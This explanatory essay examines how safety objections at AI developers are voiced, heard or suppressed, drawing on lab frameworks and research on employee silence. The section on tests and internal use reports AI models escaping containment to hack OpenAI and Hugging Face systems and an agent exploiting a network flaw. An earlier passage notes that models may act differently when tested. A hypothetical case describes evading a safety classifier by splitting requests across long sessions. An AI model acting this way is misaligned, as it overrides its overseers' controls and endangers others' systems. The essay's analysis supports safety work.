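# When safety objections from AI lab engineers get voiced, heard or suppressed

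## What it means to object that a model is not ready

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Each new model goes through several stages before public release, and at any stage an engineer or researcher may conclude that it is not ready for the next one. A safety objection is a staff member's statement, with a reason, that a model or its safeguards are not ready to move forward. It can be a comment in a review document, a message to a manager or a remark in a launch meeting. Some objections delay a launch, others are overruled, and an unknown number of concerns are never voiced. Researchers have studied what leads to each of these outcomes in hospitals and engineering for decades. The record at AI developers is much shorter, and a good part of it consists of the companies' own documents.

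Engineers who object that a model is not ready are disputing its deployment readiness, which is whether the model and its safeguards are fit for the next step. That step may be a test run, use by the company's own staff or public release. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent harm, from filters that block dangerous requests to the sealed computing environments (sandboxes) in which researchers run unfinished models. No one can measure readiness directly, so a few people judge it on partial evidence, under rules that the company largely wrote.

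### How a developer decides that a model may go on

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment (staff use the model for real work) and external deployment (customers use it). Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may halt training or hold back the release.

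Evidence about whether a model is ready comes mostly from tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, especially what it could do for a malicious user, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer system. Safety tests measure how the model behaves and whether its safeguards work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company checks for alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. It uses fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI concedes that each method has limitations. One known problem is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently during it.

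A developer's safety framework is a published policy that sets out which risks it tests for and which safeguards a given result requires before it goes on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security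 flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so it became subject to stricter requirements.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Leadership can therefore overrule an engineer's objection even if every member of the advisory group agrees with it.

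Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) gives the decision to two officers, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member accountable for carrying out the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Internal experts draft it, and colleagues comment on weak methods and missing evidence. The two officers then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it may go ahead. Afterwards, they send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Criticism of the draft therefore reaches the board, but only after the officers have decided. The board and the Trust must approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's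 models add little to the risk already present from other companies' models.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every launch. The scaling officer also approves particular development and deployment decisions between reports, and the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

The process ends with a public document, usually a system card, which reports a model's test results and safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, has chapters on internal deployment, the model's standing under the Preparedness Framework, and safeguards. OpenAI also produces a less visible document under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. In that document, the company records why it finds the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning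 might stop holding. An objection made before launch is often, in effect, a claim that one of those conditions has already been met.

An objector's case also depends on what the framework promises, and those promises have changed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to follow alone. It also commits to explaining in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's reason is that a careful developer who stops while others continue may leave the world less safe.

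An engineer could object under the old wording by showing that a required safeguard was missing, but will now more often have to argue that a risk outweighs a benefit, and reasonable colleagues can disagree about that for a long time. By August 2026 OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That month the company called the original framework, most of which dates from December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

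### Why tests and internal use now count

For most of these frameworks' short history, "ready" meant ready for customers, though OpenAI's 2025 framework already contained exceptions, such as the safeguards for Critical models during development. An incident in July 2026 moved the question to earlier stages. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to 日本時事新聞, most of this was done by a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a review that began only at release would not have covered it.

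OpenAI responded by stopping part of the training of its newest model for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and the early signs of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for tighter safeguards. A similar but smaller incident happened on September 20, when an AI agent working on a training task used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause.

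The company gives three reasons for strict controls at the research stage. The models have not yet had all the safety training and review that a released model gets. Researchers sometimes run them in much larger groups than any customer would; one attempt on a hard mathematical problem used 10,000 agents. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

Internal deployment brings a different danger, because a model that staff use for real work can reach the internet and the company's chat channels, source code and infrastructure. A mistake there can damage the systems OpenAI uses to build and run everything else. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company therefore introduced a compulsory alignment test for Astra before wider internal use. Lehane also mentioned clearer rules on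 when to escalate concerns, but did not set them out. Anthropic's policy also covers some internal models, at a minimum those that do large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that such a model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones did.

OpenAI wants to go further and require written safety arguments before any frontier training run of this kind continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) borrows the idea from aviation and nuclear power, where operators write structured arguments, called safety cases, that use evidence to show a system's risks are under control. The company calls this an aspiration and doubts that the arguments can soon be as rigorous for AI. Even a modest version would help an objector, because a written claim is easier to challenge than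 a general feeling that things are fine.

All this gives staff more points at which to object, but some leave them little time. People know a launch date weeks ahead, while a test run may start with only hours' notice, and once a model is misbehaving there may be only minutes to act. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If the automatic alarms miss a problem, a person still has to decide to give that order.

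### The path of an objection

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer finds eight days before a model's launch that a safeguard fails on a class of requests that the planned tests did not cover. The safeguard is a classifier, a program that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks. It passed the planned tests, which used single messages. But when the engineer splits requests into pieces that look harmless individually and spreads each one over a long coding session, the classifier fails to block most of them.

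Nobody has broken a rule, and the team ran every test it had promised. The engineer has tried only a few dozen sessions and does not know how many real users would think of the trick, or whether the monitoring behind the classifier would catch them.

From here the objection has six steps to get through:

1. Someone notices a problem. The engineer had to have the time, the access and the curiosity to try something outside the test plan.
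2. That person judges it serious. A few dozen sessions could point to a real hole or to a quirk, and it is tempting to assume that another team already knows.
3. The person speaks. The engineer tells a colleague or manager that the safeguard is not ready, and why.
4. The objection reaches a person with authority. A team lead may be able to get the classifier fixed but not to move the launch. At OpenAI that power lies with company leadership, at Anthropic with the two officers.
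5. That person weighs it. Somebody repeats the engineer's sessions, works out how much harm could follow and checks whether another safeguard would stop it.
6. The engineer gets an answer, or something changes: a repair, extra monitoring, a narrower release, a later date.

The fifth step is harder than it looks, because developers rely on several safeguards at once. OpenAI counts four layers: the model's own alignment, limits on what it can access, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. "The monitoring will catch it" may therefore be a good reply to the engineer, or it may be wishful thinking. In July OpenAI learned that containment alone would not hold its strongest models. The reply is credible if someone has run the monitoring on the engineer's sessions and checked the results.

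There is no objection if nobody notices a flaw or nobody takes it seriously. If an engineer judges a flaw serious but says nothing, that is silence. Silence is very hard to count because, from outside, a launch where engineers kept their doubts to themselves looks the same as one where nobody had any.

An objection is voiced once the engineer has told someone at the company, which is the third step. It is heard if it reaches someone able to act on it, who weighs it on its merits and answers it. An objection that is heard and then turned down with reasons has been overruled. Suppose the head of the launch has a second team repeat the sessions, learns that the monitoring flags nearly all of them within minutes, and writes back that the launch will go ahead for that reason. The overruled engineer may still disagree, and may be right. But a developer that never overruled anybody would never release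 anything, so the number of overruled objections is a poor measure of how safe a company is.

An objection is suppressed when somebody blocks, hides or punishes it instead of weighing it. The engineer's manager might delete the finding from the review document before the advisory group meets, or take the engineer off the launch team for raising it. The model goes out on the same day as in the overruled case, and a customer could not tell which had happened. But when an objection is overruled, someone with the power to stop the launch has looked at the evidence first.

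Many objections are probably neither heard nor suppressed. A team lead might forward an engineer's message to someone who could act on it but has four hundred others to read, and nobody opens it until two days after launch. Nobody heard the objection in time, but nobody tried to suppress it either. The same is true when the engineer gets a reply that mentions only the announced launch date, because no one has weighed the finding. Formal reporting lines may not help much here. The one in Anthropic's policy, for instance, is for suspected breaches of that policy, and failing to think of a test is not obviously a breach.

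## Why employees speak up or stay silent

The engineer who got harmful requests past a classifier eight days before a launch must decide whether to tell anyone in charge. Organizational psychologists have studied choices like this for decades, mostly in ordinary offices with much less at stake. They agree that people often keep serious concerns to themselves, but disagree about how much of this comes from fear and how much from a sense that speaking up would be pointless. A company that misjudges the cause may try to fix the wrong problem.

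### What counts as voice and as silence

In this research, employee voice means informal, voluntary communication of ideas, concerns or information about problems to someone higher up who could act on them (Morrison, 2014, *Employee Voice and Silence*). Complaining to a friend or calling a journalist does not count. Silence means withholding such input, so an engineer who never noticed a flaw is not silent in this sense.

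Researchers increasingly distinguish promotive voice, which suggests an improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns of harm or asks for something to stop. They take the distinction from Liang, Farh and Farh (2012) and use it because the two kinds of voice have different causes and effects. An engineer uses promotive voice when proposing to train a classifier on whole coding sessions, and prohibitive voice when asking to hold a launch because the classifier fails. Nearly every safety objection is prohibitive. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Speaking Up to Prevent Harm*, reviewed 48 articles on how people raise hazards at work and also placed such warnings closer to prohibitive voice. Morrison (2023) writes in *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* that prohibitive voice makes speakers more anxious, while promotive voice makes them prouder.

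Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, sort silence by its motive. Acquiescent silence comes from resignation, as when an engineer has raised similar concerns before, nothing happened, and speaking up no longer seems worthwhile. Defensive silence is self-protection by someone who expects trouble. Prosocial silence is for someone else's sake, perhaps to avoid embarrassing the colleague who built the classifier. All three look the same to a manager. Van Dyne and colleagues argue that observers misread the motives for silence more often than the motives for voice, so a launch lead may well mistake resignation for agreement.

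When many employees withhold what they know, the problem is more organizational than individual. Morrison and Milliken (2000) named this phenomenon in *Organizational silence*. In their account, employees talk to each other, watch what happens to people who speak up, and come to share a belief that doing so is dangerous, futile, or both. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which 29% of the lowest-ranking supervisors believed their employer wanted staff to speak their minds.

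### What people say stopped them

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) draws on interviews of 25 to 45 minutes with 40 full-time employees, recruited through part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. They worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and had spent four years on average in their current jobs. The researchers asked whether they had ever felt unable to raise a concern with someone above them, what it was about and what had stopped them.

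Thirty-four of the 40 (85%) had felt this way at least once. A single episode was enough to count, so it may be more telling that only about half said they generally felt comfortable taking problems to their superiors. The topic they most often avoided was the competence or performance of a boss or colleague (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35%). A man at a nonprofit described something close to the engineer's position: "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

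Explaining their silence, 30% said they feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% feared damaging a relationship they relied on. A quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, 22.5% feared punishment such as losing their job or a promotion, and 20% did not want to upset or harm someone else. Most people gave more than one reason.

Outright punishment comes fairly low on that list. The interviewees seemed to worry more about a slower process, which Milliken and colleagues piece together from the interviews and present as speculation. Coworkers stop trusting the "troublemaker", leave that person out of discussions and cooperate less. The work then becomes harder to do well, and eventually someone else gets the promotion. A company could sincerely ban retaliation without stopping any of this, because no one has clearly broken a rule.

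Forty volunteers cannot show how common silence is in general. They were fairly young and inexperienced, were recalling past events, and had signed up for a study about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with experiences to report. Milliken and colleagues suspect that any bias in the answers understates silence, since American MBA students probably like to think that they speak up.

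Many interviewees had learned their caution from others. Of the 34 who had held something back, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. One woman in finance knew that someone else had complained to the boss without result. She concluded that complaining herself would achieve nothing and make her look bad.

Other beliefs about speaking up have no such incident behind them. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied what people take for granted about when it is risky or inappropriate to speak at work. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees were reluctant to voice even suggestions that would have helped the company. They then used a survey to see how widely other people held the same beliefs, and in two more studies built questionnaires to measure five of them:

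- The boss will take criticism of a project or process personally.
- You need solid data or a ready solution before you speak.
- You should not go over your boss's head.
- You should not embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

The answers improved predictions of who stays silent, even after Detert and Edmondson took other explanations into account. A careful engineer, though, probably sees the demand for solid data as ordinary professionalism. With only a few dozen sessions as evidence and no fix to offer, the engineer spends six days on a proper test and raises the matter two days before launch, when acting on it is much harder. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. A manager who has never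 punished anybody can still have a team full of people who feel this way.

### Fear or futility

Milliken and colleagues heard about both fear and futility, and researchers have since tried to work out which matters more. *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, Rosen's column for organizational psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy may be more common than fear. A study of 33 countries that Morrison describes in the 2023 review gives another hint. In cultures that accept large differences in power, people reported more silence out of resignation and more silence for the sake of others, but no more silence out of fear.

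Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, found that the two mostly explain different things. In a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, they combined 162 papers and compared two predictors. Perceived impact is the belief that speaking up is likely to change something. Psychological safety is a belief shared in a team that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting errors or objecting. Sherf and colleagues calculated how much each contributed to predicting voice and silence:

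| | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

The table's percentages are shares of the variation that the researchers could predict, which is only part of the variation between people. So the table does not mean that a lack of safety causes 85% of all silence. The silence figures also come from far fewer respondents, roughly 12,500 compared with more than 50,000 for voice.

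Speaking up and staying silent can have different causes. On any single issue they are opposites, because an engineer either reports a flaw or doesn't. Over a year, however, the same engineer might raise ten small concerns and withhold the one that would anger a vice president. Sherf and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.15) between how much people speak up and how much they withhold. They explain this using personality research that separates the drive to pursue rewards, which they link to speaking up, from the drive to avoid threats, which they link to silence.

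They then followed a group of employees for six months and found the same pattern. Perceived impact and safety predicted later voice and silence, but voice and silence did not predict later perceptions of impact and safety. This makes reverse causation less likely, such as people going quiet first and then deciding that speaking up is unsafe. Another cause could still explain the pattern, such as a good manager who makes a team feel both safe and influential. *When Is Silence Golden?* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 168 samples with 63,134 employees and also found that the same factors predict silence and voice differently.

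If this is right, a developer that visibly acts on staff concerns should receive more of them, but may still miss the ones that people are most afraid to raise. Sherf and colleagues found that burnout was much more strongly linked to silence than to voice, which suggests that withholding concerns goes with more strain than merely having little to say. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a review of 84 studies, confirms that people who withhold more and speak less tend to be more burned out. This does not show that silence causes burnout, because exhausted people may stop raising concerns.

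Morrison reports that Liang, Farh and Farh found psychological safety to be more closely related to prohibitive voice, which includes safety objections, than to promotive voice. The 28% in the table is for voice in general, so it may understate how much psychological safety matters to someone who wants to stop a launch. Sherf and colleagues argue that even a warning is a way of pursuing a goal, since the speaker accepts a personal risk to protect the group, and report that their data fit this view. It seems wise for a company that wants to hear such warnings to work on both impact and psychological safety.

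### The engineer's choice in numbers

Morrison's 2014 review puts two judgments at the center of the decision: whether speaking will change anything, and whether it will rebound on the speaker. A simple formula combines them. The engineer speaks up if

*pB* > *rC*

Here *p* is the chance that speaking up changes the decision, and *B* is how much the engineer values that change. The chance that speaking up harms the engineer is *r*, and *C* is how bad that harm would be. Suppose *B* is 10 and *C* is 20, so the engineer cares twice as much about avoiding the personal harm as about getting a better launch decision. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters.

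| Situation | *p* | *r* | *pB* | *rC* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The launch lead often listens | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | Speaks |
| The launch lead rarely listens | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | Stays silent |
| The launch lead rarely listens, but staff have better protection | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.4 | Speaks |
| The decision is final, and staff have better protection | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 | Stays silent |

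Equivalently, *p* has to be greater than *rC*/*B*. With *r* at 0.1, the engineer needs more than a 20% chance of changing the decision. Better protection lowers that threshold to 4%, which makes speaking up worthwhile for someone who sees a 10% chance, but it does nothing for someone who sees no chance. Even if *r* fell to zero, both sides of the formula would be zero, and that engineer would still have no reason to object. If everyone at a company believes that launch dates never move, a stronger policy against retaliation will not produce objections to launches until somebody moves a date.

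*B* depends on a probability too, because the flaw may be a quirk of a few dozen sessions. If the engineer gives the flaw an even chance of being real, the expected value of changing the decision drops from 10 to 5. With *r* at 0.1, the engineer then needs a *p* above 0.4. More testing could settle the question and make the case more convincing, but it would take days. Rosen notes that managers can make more use of ideas that arrive early in a project, so *p* may be falling while the engineer collects evidence.

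People estimate *p* from what happened the last time they or a colleague spoke up. Rosen reports that employees speak up more after managers take up their ideas and less after managers reject them, although a considerate explanation weakens the effect of a rejection. An engineer who gives up after two unanswered messages may never find out that the new launch lead would have listened, so the engineer's estimate stays low. Morrison and Milliken suggested that silence can reinforce itself in this way until employees become apathetic.

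Estimates of *r* can also be wrong. Milliken and colleagues cite research in which frightened people more easily recall information that fits their fear, and so overestimate the danger. An engineer might act on an estimate of 0.1 when the real risk is 0.02. A new protection would then not affect whether staff speak up until they believe it will protect them.

### When colleagues know too

Now suppose that several people on the launch team have seen the same flaw. The engineer thinks there is a 60% chance that one of the others will report it, and that a second report would add nothing. Speaking up can then make a difference only in the other 40% of cases, so *p* falls from 0.3 to 0.12, below the 0.2 the engineer needs. If everyone reasons this way, nobody reports the flaw, although each of them would have reported it if no one else had seen it.

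In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company. Employees were less willing to raise a problem if they thought others knew about it too. The title refers to the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help a stranded driver when many others could. Experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults produced similar results.

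The calculation above can be only part of the explanation. According to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the results held even after the researchers allowed for whether people felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference. People also felt less responsible for raising a problem when others knew about it.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be especially likely where a person's peers get on well with their managers, because the person can then easily assume that one of those peers will mention the problem. None of the three studies involved anything like a model launch. The company survey could show only a correlation, and the working adults were responding to an imagined scenario. Still, getting the same result from three different designs is more convincing than getting it from one. A failed test may be less likely to reach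 the head of the launch if it appears on a dashboard that forty people can see than if it appears only on one engineer's laptop.

### Duty, loyalty and habit

The formula covers only engineers who speak to get a result. Some people speak because they consider it part of their job, or because they want a record that they warned the company. We can add a term *D* for the value of having spoken whatever happens next, so that the engineer speaks if *pB* + *D* > *rC*. If *D* is 1, an engineer with no hope of changing the decision will speak when *r* is 0.02, because *rC* is then 0.4, but will stay silent when *r* is 0.1, because *rC* is then 2. So protection can produce objections even where *p* is zero, but only from people who value having spoken regardless of the result.

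People who feel a duty to speak up may still stay silent. Milliken and colleagues interviewed a man at a financial services firm who saw his employer phasing out a coworker for no clear reason. He felt "a moral imperative to act" but did nothing, because he thought he would lose his job or fall out of favor.

Researchers know surprisingly little about how duty affects whether employees speak up. Morrison's 2023 review of 158 papers identifies ethical voice, meaning speaking up about right and wrong, as the field's biggest gap. Most researchers have not distinguished voice that helps others from voice that helps the organization, and the standard questionnaires have no questions about reporting misconduct, harassment or fraud. Some industrial relations scholars make the harsher criticism that the field recognizes only voice that serves management, which Morrison partly concedes.

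An objection to a launch can be awkward in this way. It might save the company from a scandal, but the delay costs money now, and the objection may mainly benefit strangers whose computer systems an attacker would otherwise have broken into. It is therefore uncertain how well the figures for impact and safety apply to objections that management would rather not receive.

Loyalty can lead employees to speak up or to stay silent. An engineer who cares about the company may speak up to protect it, and the economist Albert Hirschman argued that loyalty strongly affects whether unhappy people complain or leave. But an engineer who likes the colleague responsible for a classifier may keep quiet about its problems to spare that person's feelings. One woman told Milliken and colleagues that she did not want to go over the head of a boss she liked, because he would feel that she was "snitching on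 him". She might have kept quiet even if she had faced no risk herself.

Habit may matter most when people never consciously decide whether to speak up. Morrison argues that much silence involves no weighing of costs and benefits, because fear can cut careful thinking short. The beliefs that Detert and Edmondson studied can also take effect even when a manager is approachable. An engineer who learned in an earlier job that junior staff don't hold up launches may never estimate *p*.

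## Psychological safety and what it can change

If fear keeps engineers quiet, a company might try to make its teams feel safer. Sherf and colleagues found that psychological safety predicted silence far better than perceived impact did. Management advisers often tell companies to raise psychological safety, hoping that people will object more often and that launches will become safer as a result. Researchers have fairly good evidence that people who feel safe in their team also tend to speak more openly within it, but they know much less about what happens once an objection leaves the team.

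### What the questionnaire measures

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) introduced psychological safety as a belief that a whole team shares. Members of a safe team are confident that their colleagues won't humiliate or punish them for taking interpersonal risks, such as asking for help, which can make a person look incompetent.

Edmondson measured this belief with seven statements, which team members rate from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In paraphrase, they are:

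1. Teammates often hold your mistakes against you (reversed).
2. Members can bring up problems and difficult issues.
3. People here sometimes reject others for being different (reversed).
4. Taking a risk in this team is safe.
5. Asking teammates for help is hard (reversed).
6. Nobody here would undermine my work on purpose.
7. The team values and uses my particular skills.

Agreeing with a reversed statement lowers the score. Only the statement about problems and difficult issues is directly about objections, and none of the seven statements mentions anyone outside the team, so an engineer could honestly give the team the highest score while believing that the head of the launch hates bad news.

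In a team that is psychologically safe in Edmondson's sense, a colleague can tell an engineer that a few dozen test sessions are weak evidence, and the engineer is confident that nobody will hold the attempt against them. People often confuse this kind of safety with comfort, but Edmondson did not mean permissiveness or constant good cheer. She points out that members of close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree with each other. The management professor Peter Cappelli told Fortune (2023) that a "no bad ideas" culture may lead people to think that poor work has no consequences.

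Trust is more closely related to psychological safety. In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) explain that trust concerns whether I give you the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety concerns whether I expect others to give it to me. Trust can also exist between two people, so an engineer may share every concern privately with one trusted colleague and then say nothing in the launch meeting. Edmondson admits, though, that her data could not conclusively separate the two.

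Job security also differs from psychological safety. Edmondson expected companies to offer less job security in future, but thought that teams could still be an important source of psychological safety. A contractor whose job ends in March may speak freely in team meetings that a colleague with a job for life dreads.

### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

Edmondson tested whether psychologically safer teams did more of what she calls learning behavior, such as discussing errors, asking for feedback and testing assumptions. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. The teams' work ranged from building chairs to designing new products. Two or three managers who received each team's work also rated the team.

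Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with the members' own ratings of learning behavior (1 would be a perfect match). The same people had answered both sets of questions, so a generally happy team might have scored high on both. The correlation with the outside managers' ratings of learning behavior was 0.60, which is still strong.

Teams with more learning behavior also got better performance ratings from those managers. Once Edmondson controlled for learning behavior, psychological safety no longer significantly predicted performance. This fits her view that psychological safety helps performance only through the learning behavior it encourages.

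In interviews, workers who stained furniture parts described how their team had changed. When someone complained about drips, they used to look for something the complainer had done wrong. Two years later, under a different structure, they thanked the person and fixed the drips.

Edmondson surveyed one company at one point in time, so she could not show that psychological safety caused the openness. Openness may partly cause psychological safety, because a team whose members object and come to no harm will probably feel safer afterwards.

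### Better hospital units, more recorded errors

Edmondson had come across the subject a few years earlier in a hospital study with a puzzling result. The 1996 paper opens with a nurse finding a bag of lidocaine hanging in place of a heart patient's heparin. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient by then. According to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper on the practitioner website Psych Safety, Edmondson expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors.

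For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. Edmondson compared these rates with survey answers from 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists. Unexpectedly, units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching higher tended to have more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

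Her explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching. The correlation was only 0.31, and not statistically significant, for errors that also turned up in the chart review, which depends less on staff's willingness to report. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit.

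Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and that a nurse who had made a mistake said she was made to feel like a naughty two-year-old. Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Edmondson told the magazine that this was a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, not of a whole organization's culture.

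With only eight units, even the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could be due to chance. Edmondson also could not tell how many errors each unit had actually made, and she only speculates that open units make fewer.

A recorded error count is the number of actual errors multiplied by the share that comes to light. Suppose an open unit makes 20 errors and 90% come to light, while a fearful unit makes 40 and 20% come to light. The records show 18 errors for the open unit and 8 for the fearful one, so the more dangerous unit looks safer. But the records would be the same if the open unit had made 36 errors and the fearful unit 16, with half coming to light in each. Nobody could tell from the counts alone which unit made more errors.

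If an AI developer logs 18 safety objections before one launch and 8 before the next, the second model may be better, or staff may have learned to keep quiet. To find out which, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. For example, it could go back through old test logs and check how many of the serious failures anyone had raised.

### How strong the links are

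Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. These are some of the correlations they found between individuals' sense of psychological safety and other things, after correcting for imprecise measurement:

| | Correlation with psychological safety |
|---|---|
| Learning behavior | 0.62 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 |
| Task performance | 0.43 |
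| Voice | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.31 is moderate. If psychological safety and speaking up both follow a bell curve, about 60% of the people who feel safer than average also speak up more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The figure for voice, 0.31, comes from only eight samples. Frazier and colleagues define voice as suggesting improvements, so the figure, like the 28% from Sherf and colleagues, may be too low for warnings about safety. It also compares individuals, and there were too few studies of whole teams to calculate a figure for them, although advice about psychological safety is mostly about teams.

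Other problems probably make the correlations look too strong. Only 13% of them came from different sources, such as an employee's answers about psychological safety and a supervisor's rating of performance. Correlations were 27% higher when all the data came from the same people at the same time than when it came from different people at different times. Among individuals, the correlation with task performance was 0.40 when someone had judged the performance and 0.07 when researchers used an objective measure, such as course results. It was also much stronger in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19), so journals may have been less likely to publish weak results.

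A team's sense of safety may not last. Liang, Farh and Farh asked the same people about psychological safety twice, six weeks apart, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.27, according to Frazier and colleagues. A company that surveys its staff every January may therefore know little about how safe the launch team feels in June.

### What people in AI teams held back

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied AI teams' "license to critique", meaning how free members feel to raise ethical concerns, including ones the company's guidelines don't list. Companies are reluctant to let outsiders sit in on such discussions, so the researchers used a card game. Players draw an AI product (such as autonomous food delivery), add a complication (such as a blind user or random crashes), and discuss what could go wrong.

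Sixteen people in four existing teams each played the game for an hour and a half. Two teams worked for an American technology company, one of them on ethics reviews, and a third worked for a European streaming company. The fourth was a group of activists, included for comparison. Afterward, the researchers interviewed all but one of the players individually and asked how the game differed from their usual discussions.

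One woman at the streaming company found it hard to voice criticism in large meetings where someone presented a new technology and others responded with approving emojis and praise in the chat. A woman at the American company had heard that she was "too negative at work", and she was trying to be a team player and save her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. These are two people's accounts, and neither woman described anyone threatening a penalty. Both hesitated because they had learned that criticism spoils the mood.

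Colleagues could also set a concern aside as out of scope without disputing it. One interviewee said engineers sometimes dismissed a problem as an edge case that would never happen. The engineer who got past the classifier could easily hear the same thing.

What people said also depended on who was in the room. Some were more careful around managers or people from other teams, though members of the one team that played with its manager said they could speak freely. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken herself.

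During one game, the "random crashes" card prompted a man to tell his colleagues that he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. The team built physical systems and often discussed safety, but he had never told them this before. Widder and colleagues doubt that such openness extends to discussions of real products. One participant had noticed in earlier training sessions that people became defensive once the discussion turned to their own projects.

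With so few people, the researchers could identify ways criticism gets held back but could not tell how common they are. They did not measure psychological safety, and many of the concerns they heard about, such as jobs lost to automation, go beyond whether a model is ready for launch.

### From a safer team to a safer launch

The case for psychological safety as a way to prevent bad launches needs four premises:

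1. Members of safer teams voice more objections.
2. Those objections reach the people who decide.
3. Those people act on them.
4. Launches become safer as a result.

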